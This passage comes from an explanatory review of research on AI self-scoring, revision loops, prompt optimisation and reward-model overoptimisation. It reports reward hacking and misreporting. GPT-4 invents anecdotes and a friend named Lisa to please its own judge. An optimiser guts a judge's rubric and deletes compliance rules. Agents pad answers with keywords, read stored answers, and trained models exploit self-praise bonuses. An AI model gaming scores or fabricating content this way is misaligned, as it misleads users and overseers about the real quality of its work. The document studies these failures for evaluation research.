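Light tails are also not enough if the error depends on quality. In one of their examples, the scorer is unbiased at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling work. A scorer of reports might, for instance, be exact for very good and very bad reports but noisy for those with a true quality between 5 and 7. Nearly all the highest scores would then go to reports with a true quality of 7 or less, because large errors on ordinary reports are more common than outstanding reports.

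### Experiments on repeated attempts

An early demonstration came from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to older sets. Programs were accepted if they passed the original tests, and the extended tests determined whether accepted programs were correct. From each model they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, then calculated the accuracy the model would reach if it could retry without limit.

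Accepted programs from weaker models were faulty more often than those from stronger models. In many cases, they were correct less often than the first attempts of a strong model such as GPT-4o, so the weaker model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. The faults were often ordinary. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and an accepted program turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

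Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for accepting faulty work. A correct program earned 1 point, a task with no accepted program earned nothing, and an accepted faulty program lost between 0 and 8 points. There was no penalty for making more attempts. When a faulty program lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best policy was not to attempt the tasks. When the penalty was low, the best limit was much higher for some models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

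They also fitted a model like the mixed case above to the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The gate accepts every correct program and 25% of faulty ones. Under these assumptions, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, but one accepted on the third attempt is more likely to be faulty than correct. If accepting a faulty program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good.

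These results don't measure self-scoring directly, because the tests are external to the model being scored. They suggest that retrying against a self-score would let more faulty work through, at least where the self-score has a higher false acceptance rate. The language-model judges in Iyengar's study accepted about half of the wrong MATH-500 answers. On HumanEval+, the original tests accepted between 1.5% and 31% of the faulty programs, depending on the model that wrote them.

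The 1.5% was for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and the 31% was for GPT-4o. GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, but the tests detect a smaller share of them. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are faulty more often, because weaker models write more faulty programs to begin with. If 90% of a model's programs are correct and the gate accepts 31% of the faulty ones, 97% of the accepted programs are correct. If only 10% are correct and the gate accepts 1.5% of the faulty ones, that figure is 88%. An owner who switches to a stronger generator therefore can't assume that the gate's false acceptance rate will stay the same.

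Developers often have a model attempt maths problems repeatedly, then train it on the solutions that pass an automatic check. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the more attempts it takes to find a passing solution, the more likely that solution is to be a false positive. Suppose the check accepts all correct solutions and 5% of faulty ones. If half of the attempts at a problem pass, about 5% of the passing solutions are faulty. If one attempt in eight passes, 37% are faulty. If only one in twenty passes, wrongly accepted solutions account for all the passes.

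To test this, they grouped problems by how many attempts it took for the check to give both a pass and a failure, and had human experts examine a sample of the passing solutions. The experts judged 28% faulty for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models also found more faulty solutions in the groups that took more attempts, but they greatly underestimated the number. In the five-to-eight group, they judged only 24% and 13% faulty, so an audit relying on either model would have missed at least half of the faulty solutions there.

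Iyengar's study also covers how an owner should divide a fixed computing budget between generating more answers and checking them. Its method, SPLIT, uses a small sample of tasks with known answers to estimate how often the generator succeeds and how often the gate errs, then predicts the success rate of each option. On new tasks, the best version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

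The best threshold depended on the number of attempts. When an agent that repaired software had only one attempt, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct repairs and the agent could not try again. SPLIT used no gate for one attempt, a lenient gate for two attempts and a stricter gate for four or more. Under this measure, a faulty repair is no worse than no repair. An owner who would rather have no report than a faulty one should prefer a stricter gate than SPLIT's, and fewer attempts.

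### Retrying with an accurate check

Retrying can still be useful. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per fault, it produced repairs that passed the tests for 56%, while the best system at the time repaired 43% in one attempt. Retrying could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% for about $11 in total, compared with 24.0% for $39 using one attempt per fault with GPT-4o.

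The 56% may be somewhat too high, because the same tests selected the repairs and graded them, so any faulty repair that passed the tests counted as a success. Formal mathematics avoids this problem because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Given many attempts at formal proofs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more problems than GPT-4o did with one attempt.

A check that wrongly rejects good work wastes an attempt, but this does less damage than accepting faulty work because the pipeline can usually try again. Brown and colleagues found that the tests rejected some correct solutions for 35 of the 122 problems they examined in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

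Most of the benefit of retrying disappears when the pipeline can't identify the good attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of MATH problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues had the pipeline choose an answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

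The more attempts are allowed, the more accurate the gate must be. Iyengar proves that over k attempts, false acceptance lowers the chance of delivering good work by at most k times the average false acceptance rate, compared with a gate that never accepts faulty work. At a rate of 0.1%, ten attempts lower that chance by at most one percentage point. If the gate in the mixed case had that rate instead of 10%, ten attempts would deliver good work on nearly all the tasks the model can do, with a precision of 99%.

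## How can repeated revision raise the score but not the quality?

When a pipeline has the model revise a rejected report instead of starting over, it gives the model the rejected version and the judge's comments. The comments can help the model correct real faults, but they also reveal what the judge rewards.

The best-known version of this loop is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a framework in which a model generates feedback on its own output and repeatedly revises it. In the running example, the model writes a report and then, prompted as a judge, gives it a 6 and comments that the argument needs more concrete evidence. The model can then revise the report by finding evidence in its source material or by adding sentences that only look like evidence. A judge that can't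 tell the difference will give the new version a higher score either way.

The optimisation happens in the context, the text that the model reads before it writes, because revision doesn't alter the model's weights (the internal values that training adjusts). After three rounds, the context can contain three sets of comments, which together describe fairly well what the judge scores highly. Researchers call reward hacking that arises this way in-context reward hacking.

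Suppose each revision adds 0.2 to a report's true quality and 0.7 to its score, because some of the changes improve only the score. If the report starts at 6 on both measures and needs a score of 8 to be accepted, it passes after three revisions with a score of 8.1 and a true quality of 6.6.

### One essay, revised five times

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the text of one such loop, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 both revised and scored a short student essay about happiness. The table gives its scores out of 10 for two of the categories it rated.

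| Version | What GPT-4 changed as author | What GPT-4 then asked for as judge | Depth | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | Specific examples or personal anecdotes | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | Added metaphors | Personal examples or anecdotes | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | Added a story about the writer's college years and a quotation from Seneca | More anecdotes | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | Added a best friend, Lisa, who is a successful lawyer | More sensory language | 10 | 10 |
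| 4 | Made the wording more ornate | More sensory language | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | Made the wording more ornate again | More sensory language | 10 | 9 |

The original essay mentions neither the college years nor Lisa. GPT-4 invented both because the judge had asked for anecdotes, and the judge praised them for making the essay more relatable. In a real college application, they would be false statements about the applicant. The rubric describes top-scoring style as honest, but a judge that sees only the text can't check whether Lisa exists. Neither could a human reader given only the third version, so even human ratings would be an imperfect measure of true quality here.

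The loop also continued because the prompts required the judge to suggest improvements even to a well-written essay, and required the author to make real edits. In a second published run, GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, ignored its instructions and returned an essay unchanged. When it judged the same essay again, it lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7 and its score for depth from 9 to 8. If every category had to reach 8, as in the Self-Reflection Quality Gate, the essay would have passed the first time and failed the second.

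### The full essay experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised the essays five times, with the same model acting as both author and judge. The rubric covered conventions (such as grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, and the judge also gave an overall score.

The author and the judge each saw one or three previous rounds of the conversation, which gave four combinations and a total of 92 series of revisions per model. They saw the same amount of history in two of the combinations and different amounts in the other two.

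For comparison, 23 human annotators with a background in the humanities used the same rubric. Three rated each essay, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series. Pan and colleagues also used an "offline" judge, the same model with the same instructions but without the earlier conversation. Its scores had no effect on the revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The in-loop judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell at the last revision. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. Conventions was the only rubric item on which both the in-loop judge's and the human scores kept rising. On the other items, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few.

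The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was statistically significant only when author and judge were given the same history, and it was wider when they shared three rounds than one. The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its scores were also higher than the human scores, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

### Shared blind spots or a shared conversation?

Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and judge based on the same model misread the rubric in the same way. Both can then treat a harmful edit as an improvement, and successive edits move the essay towards text that both misjudge. They also suggest that the problem gets worse when the author and judge share a longer conversation, because the instructions that distinguish their roles make up less of what the model reads.

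The offline judge's results complicate this explanation, because it was the same model and should have had the same blind spots, yet it largely agreed with the humans. The conversation therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model. A judge whose context includes its own recent request for an anecdote may give credit when one appears. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also had at least one earlier round in its context when the histories were unequal, and the gap was not significant there. With only 23 essays in each combination, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a smaller gap.

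Pan and colleagues did not test a judge from another model family reading the same conversation. If its scores had also drifted away from the human ones, the conversation would be the more likely cause. Without that test, we can't tell from their experiment how much of the effect comes from using one model in both roles. Two models are also too few to establish that the problem shrinks as models improve.

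### Revisions that only sound better

The effects of revision are easier to see in translation, because a translation can be compared with a reference. The paper *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models that revised their own translations for up to ten rounds. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error deducts 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25.

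In one example, a speaker says in Yoruba that his team has 4-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as four non-diabetic rats developing diabetes. The table compares GPT-4's revisions using its own feedback with its revisions using feedback from InstructScore, a separate model that could see the reference translation.

| Version | Human score, own feedback | GPT-4's own score | Human score, outside feedback |
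|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | −12 | −10 | −2 |
| Second revision | −11 | 0 | −1 |

Using its own feedback, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but it kept the rats and the reversed meaning. It then rated the translation perfect. InstructScore's feedback gave the location, type and severity of the errors, but not the corrections. GPT-4 could therefore produce a much better translation itself once the errors were pointed out.

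Self-scores also rose over the rounds in the larger samples, but an automatic comparison with the reference translations showed no matching improvement. A graduate student who scored a sample of Yoruba translations from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini found no measurable improvement after ten rounds. GPT-4's self-scores exceeded the human scores by an average of 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end. Automatic measures of fluency and understandability did improve, which may make matters worse for users who can't read the original, because they have less reason to suspect a fluent mistranslation.

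The loop's acceptance rule also pushed the scores up. It kept a revision only if its self-score was higher than the previous version's, so the recorded score could never fall. Under this rule, the recorded score would tend to rise even if the judge were unbiased and the work never improved. Suppose ten revisions leave a report's true quality at 6, and each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the eleven scores, including the original's, would average 7.6.

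Xu and colleagues attribute the widening gap to what they call "self-bias", which is much the same as self-preference. In one test, they had models paraphrase another system's translations without trying to improve them. Quality fell, but the models rated the paraphrases as improvements. These ratings may reflect a preference for the models' own style or, as the results of Roytburg and colleagues would suggest, an inability to detect the drop in quality.

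A revision loop can also do harm when its judge measures its target correctly. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt had a model revise tweets to increase engagement. Pan and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the tweets became more toxic, as measured with simulated humans. A gate that scored only engagement would have passed them.

### Results with newer models

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the essay experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patent applications for nine inventions and revised them over several rounds. A language-model judge, called separately, scored each draft on five criteria. The drafting model received the judge's report before revising in one condition, and only an instruction to improve the draft in the other.

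At the model's lowest reasoning setting, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 by round 4 with the judge's reports, and to 6.33 without them. At a much higher setting, it rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the reports and to 6.73 without them. Scores levelled off without the reports but kept rising with them.

The reports therefore added about 0.4 points to the score. They may have identified real weaknesses, or they may have shown the author what this judge scores highly. The scores don't show which, because the same judge wrote the reports and graded the results.

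A patent attorney's ratings of 22 drafts give some indication of which gains to trust. The judge's scores correlated well with the attorney's for the quality of the figures (0.83) and fairly well for the strength of the technical disclosure (0.62), but barely at all for how well an application would withstand a patent office's objections (0.04). The correlation was also weak for the strength of the claims (0.10), but the judge and attorney differed by only 0.3 points on average there, so the drafts may have been about equally strong. Overall, the judge scored the drafts 1.85 points higher than the attorney. Koike-Akino and colleagues caution that a higher score from the judge doesn't establish that a professional would see the same improvement.

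Simulated peer review shows a similar rise. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models reviewed research papers, and the rejected papers were revised based on those reviews and reviewed again. The average score of papers written by language models rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and the reviewers had accepted all of them after two rounds of revision and review. Some of the rise could be regression to the mean, because only papers with low scores were revised.

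Revision can stop on its own when no judge requests changes. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times, with no scores or comments. At the model's most predictable setting, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. The judge's constant requests for changes may therefore explain much of the drift in the essay experiment. A Gemini model preferred the final version of all ten abstracts it examined, but no human expert checked whether they had improved.

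### Advice that improved and then got worse

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a longer series of revisions in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 turned an analysis of rice yields on a Japanese farm into advice for farmers, then revised the advice ten times. In each round, it wrote code for further analyses and used the results to rewrite its recommendations. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language-model judges scored all eleven versions, in random order, on seven criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

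| Average score | First version | Highest average | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (third revision) | 2.64 |
| Language-model judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (fourth revision) | 5.18 |

The early revisions made the advice more useful. For example, the first version recommended shallow flooding during hot weather, while the third revision gave water depths in centimetres and temperatures at which to act. Later versions became long and abstract, and they included economic reasoning even though the farm data contained no costs or prices. Both groups still gave these versions higher marks for considering costs. When raters score advice on whether it discusses costs, even experts can reward a discussion that no data supports.

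The crop scientists and the judges both saw the advice improve and then decline, but the scientists rated the last version a full point below the first, while the judges rated it above the first. An acceptance threshold of 5 for the judges' average score would have rejected the first version and accepted the last.

On average, the judges scored each criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the crop scientists did. They were better at ranking the versions than at scoring them, although individual judges varied widely. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared each judge's highest-scoring version with the crop scientists' on eight measures (the seven criteria and their average). For Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, the two versions were at most one round apart on seven of the eight measures. For Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, they were that close on only one. Choosing rounds at random would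 have produced about two.

The study shows that revision alone can make work worse, and that the model doing the revising may be poorly suited to detect this. It doesn't show that pursuing a score caused the decline, because none of these scores influenced the revisions. The ranking of the judges is also tentative, because it is based on a single series of eleven texts about one farm.

### Tasks on which revision helps

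Revision tends to help when the feedback contains information the model lacked or had missed. When a program crashes, it produces an error message that the model did not write, and Pan and colleagues note that earlier studies found large improvements from revising code. The rice advice improved while new analyses added useful facts about the farm. In the Yoruba example, InstructScore could locate the errors because it had a correct translation to compare against, which most pipelines lack.

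Self-feedback can work when the fault is easy to check. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, models had to use about 30 given words in a text and then list any they had missed. GPT-3.5 succeeded in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% after five revisions. Even here, its estimate of its progress rose much faster than the true figure, and the improvement then levelled off. Training may extend the range of faults a model can find. For example, DeepSeekMath-V2 successfully revised its own mathematical proofs after it was trained to assess them honestly.

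Without new information, most of the benefit of revision comes early. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much information each revision added on a question-answering task and found that self-revision stopped helping after the first pass. It recommends using the remaining computation for independent attempts or outside checks. Independent attempts avoid what *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) calls anchoring, in which revision ties the model to an early mistake. GPT-4 kept "rats" in its translation through two revisions, but a fresh translation might have gotten the animals right.

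*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of systems that improve their own work, argues that the quality of the evaluator limits how much any such system can improve. The essay and rice experiments suggest that results can also get worse after they stop improving. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes that evaluators grade an agent using signals recorded in external systems, not the agent's account of what it did.

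Revision also helps less when the work is already good. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), subject experts rated answers before and after revision, and they were more likely to say that an answer needed no further work if they had rated it highly. The paper recommends revising only answers whose estimated quality falls below a usable level. If that estimate is a self-score, the pipeline may not revise faulty answers that the model has overrated.

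## What happens when prompts or models are optimised against the score?

Developers can automate prompt tuning with a second model, the optimiser, which rewrites the instructions based on the cases that failed. The software then reruns the pipeline and keeps the version that scores best. If the optimiser finds a weakness in the scoring, the new instructions may score best by exploiting it.

### Prompts that won without improving the work

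*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops in production. The loops covered ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each, nine on legal and commercial documents and one on code quality. Wahi lists eleven ways the scoring failed.

In one early prototype, an optimiser revised the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, aiming to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings, and the software that read its output silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's earlier mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The selection rule promoted this prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

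Another optimiser worked on an agent that checked documents for compliance. A judge compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser had the agent open every explanation with set phrases full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more accurate at finding defects.

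Errors in the reference answers did lasting damage too. A fault in the software that imported reviewers' decisions labelled an agreement compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission and lost the point for it. To correct this apparent mistake, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. This made the agent worse at every agreement with the same defect, whereas a fixed prompt would have lost only a single point.

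In some early runs the agents could also reach the stored answers, and they scored 100% on a suite where clean runs scored 68.1%.

### Six attempts to improve the judge

An owner who finds a judge too lenient will probably try to write a better rubric. Wahi did this with the code-quality judge. The judge had, for example, given 4 out of 5 to a library that contained passwords and discarded every error message, and had described the error handling as defensive. The table shows six rounds of changes, tested on 54 code repositories.

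| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement with reference rating | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a second kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, not after | 51.9% | 0.57 |

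Wahi concludes that a judge may ignore advice in a rubric but must follow a constraint on the order of its output. When the score comes first, the model commits to a number and then writes reasons to support it.

The evidence for this is weak. The best round matched the reference ratings exactly on 28 repositories, and the original matched on 25. Wahi ran each version only once, although rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case. Senior engineers supplied the reference ratings for only 15 repositories, and a model tuned to match them rated the other 39, so the table largely measures agreement between two models.

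Tuning a judge can also overfit it to the tuning examples. One version reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 repositories used to tune it but 51.9% on all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39.

### Wahi's safeguards

Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses the failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. Only a coordinating agent can run the tests and edit the prompt.

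Fixed rules check each draft before the Teacher sees it. A draft may add only one example and normally make only two edits. It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the edited prompt must still load correctly and ask for the same output format. The Teacher's approval cannot override a rejection by these rules. The coordinating agent applies a draft that passes both stages, reruns the suite, and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

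Over about fifty rounds, the log records 13 rejections:

- Six changes lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.
- Three told the agent to read files or run commands.
- Two added too many examples.
- One replaced the rubric with a placeholder.
- One passed a case that no honest run could pass.

The Teacher had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, which suggests that a model can't reliably predict a prompt's effect by reading it. The total of 13 probably overstates how much gaming the rules stopped. The two drafts with too many examples had followed the optimiser's own instructions, which allowed three. The placeholder also appears in the log as a rejection, although by Wahi's account the selection rule promoted that prompt and a person caught it.

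Rerunning the suite helps only if its scoring is sound. The keyword-laden explanations raised the measured pass rate, so they would have passed this test. Holding back some cases wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because the same judge would have scored them.

The first unpassable case was a faulty test that required the agent to report the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible analysis would do that, so a perfect score showed that a run had reached the stored answers. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and investigates any perfect score. In a suite of 47 cases with one unpassable case, an honest run can score at most 97.9%. The method takes little effort, but it wouldn't reveal an agent that flatters the judge without seeing the answers, or one that fails the planted case on purpose.

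Wahi is the sole author, used one family of models, and can't release the systems, so nobody else can reproduce the figures. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases. Only the largest offers much evidence of real improvement. Its pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 that the optimiser never saw. Wahi considers this unlikely to be coincidence, but the second gain amounts to only two cases. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how common they are or how much PROCTOR reduces them.

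*Regimes* (2026) describes another prompt-improvement loop, which prevents the optimiser from changing the diagnostic categories so that it can't alter the standard it is judged by. Even so, in one run the loop accepted five changes that made the prompt longer but no more accurate.

### When the measure changes along with the agent

Many pipelines have no good measure to keep fixed. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that develops its measure and its agent together. One loop writes "skills", pieces of advice that the agent reads before a task. The other builds the measure from small checks, each for one kind of defect, such as a claim with no citation. The skills loop learns from the practice attempts that the measure marks as failures.

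Such a system could easily drift towards a lenient measure. To prevent this, the second loop selects measures mainly for their agreement with ten reference items and never for the scores they give the agent. A locked set of test tasks, which neither loop reads, shows whether the agent has improved.

On programming and database queries, where correct answers exist, the agents improved about as much as agents trained with those answers. The third task, writing sections of analyst reports, had no correct answers, only a rubric. One part of the rubric counted the tags that link figures to their evidence.

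In the first runs, the skills raised the rubric score by 0.26 on a 0-to-1 scale, partly by exploiting this count. At the peak, about 30% of the tags had no number beside them because the agent had written the tag instead of the number. It also invented confident forecasts, which earned marks for style. A judge outside both loops compared the reports with those the agent wrote before it had any skills, and preferred the earlier ones in 88% of the pairs where its verdict was consistent.

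Zhang and colleagues added a check for tags without numbers and rewrote the feedback to ask for both a tag and a number. The share of such tags fell to about 1%, and the rubric score rose further. The outside judge still preferred the earlier reports, mainly because it objected to the tags, which the format required. The researchers then explained the format to the judge and had it compare the same pairs again. The table shows how often it preferred the later reports.

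| | Judge not told the format | Judge told the format |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12% | 52% |
| After the repair | 13% | 77% |

Once the judge was told the format, it rated even the gamed reports about as highly as the earlier ones, so its first verdict had exaggerated the harm. The 77% also calls for some caution, because Zhang and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing verdicts they thought mistaken, and no human rated the reports. The outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also from the same family as the model that wrote the reports, Claude Opus 4.7.

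They also removed the safeguards that tied the measure to the reference items. In all three repeats on the report task, the measure then passed 94–100% of practice attempts, compared with 75–83% with the safeguards. The agents did just as well on the locked tasks without the safeguards, apparently because practice helped even when the measure wasn't useful. An owner therefore can't conclude from an agent's improvement that its acceptance gate works.

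### How far can training push a score?

Training puts much more pressure on the score than prompt search does, because it changes the model itself. Developers often train chat models against a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons which answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the main early study of the effects of optimising against a reward model.

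Human ratings of every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. They treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from the large one and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy. They then optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to produce answers with high proxy scores.

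They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more the probabilities of different answers have changed. For best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

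α reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on the reward model. R is measured from the starting model's average, in standard deviations of the gold score.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gold reward is 1.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold reward |
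|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is therefore about as good as choosing from 6. The proxy reward rises throughout, so an owner who sees only the proxy can't tell where the peak is. By these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times the distance of its own.

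The curves describe averages over many questions. Results on a single question can be erratic, as with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score. Among 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge and a lower gold score. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge, so the gold reward is evidently an imperfect measure too.

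Normally distributed scoring errors alone can't explain the fall in gold reward, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better within the range the proxy learned from, but the proxy keeps rewarding length far beyond that range.

Larger reward models and more comparison data both led to higher gold rewards. When the model being trained was larger, it gained less because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from that starting point. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of βd log k from splitting training into k equal stages and retraining the proxy on fresh labels at each stage, but they didn't test this.

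*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. How the curve depends on the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but didn't find an explicit law for it.

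These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the proxies stayed fixed during optimisation. The coefficients won't carry over to a current model that scores itself, but the results are a reasonable warning that its quality could also rise and then fall.

### Training against a rubric

Developers now also train models on a language model's rubric scores, which lets them cover tasks that have no automatic test, such as writing and health advice. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the judge to see whether the model being trained would find them.

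Researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on scores from the larger Qwen3.5-27B. In each biased run, an answer earned a bonus of 0.5 if it had a particular feature: certain words, a certain format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for itself. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, where the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

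Self-praise is the bias closest to a self-score, because the model's answer earns marks for including a claim that it is good. The table gives results on tests related to the training data, and higher results are better.

| Model | Instruction-following test | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

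Training against the judge that gave self-praise higher scores made the model worse than it was without training. Models trained with bonuses for certain words or for blessings still improved on HealthBench, but by less than they would have without the bonuses.

The hacking could take a long time to appear. On the instruction-following data, it began around step 116 for the favoured words but only around step 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model finds a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tends to accompany good answers. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, while self-praise was much less common in them. Once hacking began, use of the feature usually grew quickly. An owner who stops checking after a few hundred clean steps may miss the hacking.

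Another language-model evaluation might also miss it. The self-praising model trained on the instruction-following data scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator shares some of the preferences the model learned to exploit.

The experiment can't show how often real judges cause this much damage, because the biases were planted and the bonus was large. But Wang and colleagues cite several earlier training projects in which models learned to exploit a judge's unintended bias toward length, flattery or self-praise.

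A similar problem can arise when developers train a model on the outputs that a checker has accepted. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) predicts that errors will become concentrated among those the checker can't detect. The rejection rate will then fall, and the accepted outputs will score as nearly perfect. Because both figures come from the checker, only outside evidence would show that the accepted work hadn't improved as much as its scores.

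### Models that supply their own reward

In the experiments described so far, the judge stayed fixed while the model trained. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to write answers and judge them, so training changed the judge too. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a Meta model, on a few thousand human-written answers and examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. Training on pairs of its best- and worst-scoring answers produced the next version, which repeated the process.

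| | After initial training | After one self-rewarding round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers scored 5 that humans ranked best | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Average length of answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Both the answers and the judging improved, and the researchers also preferred the later versions in a small blind comparison. Some of the gain may come from length, since language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. The model made little or no progress on mathematics and logical reasoning.

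The third row matters most for an acceptance gate. Human raters had ranked about three answers per prompt, so an answer picked at random would be the best roughly 35% of the time. An answer that the model gave full marks was the best only 43% of the time. The model had become better at comparing answers, but full marks were still weak evidence that an answer was the best available.

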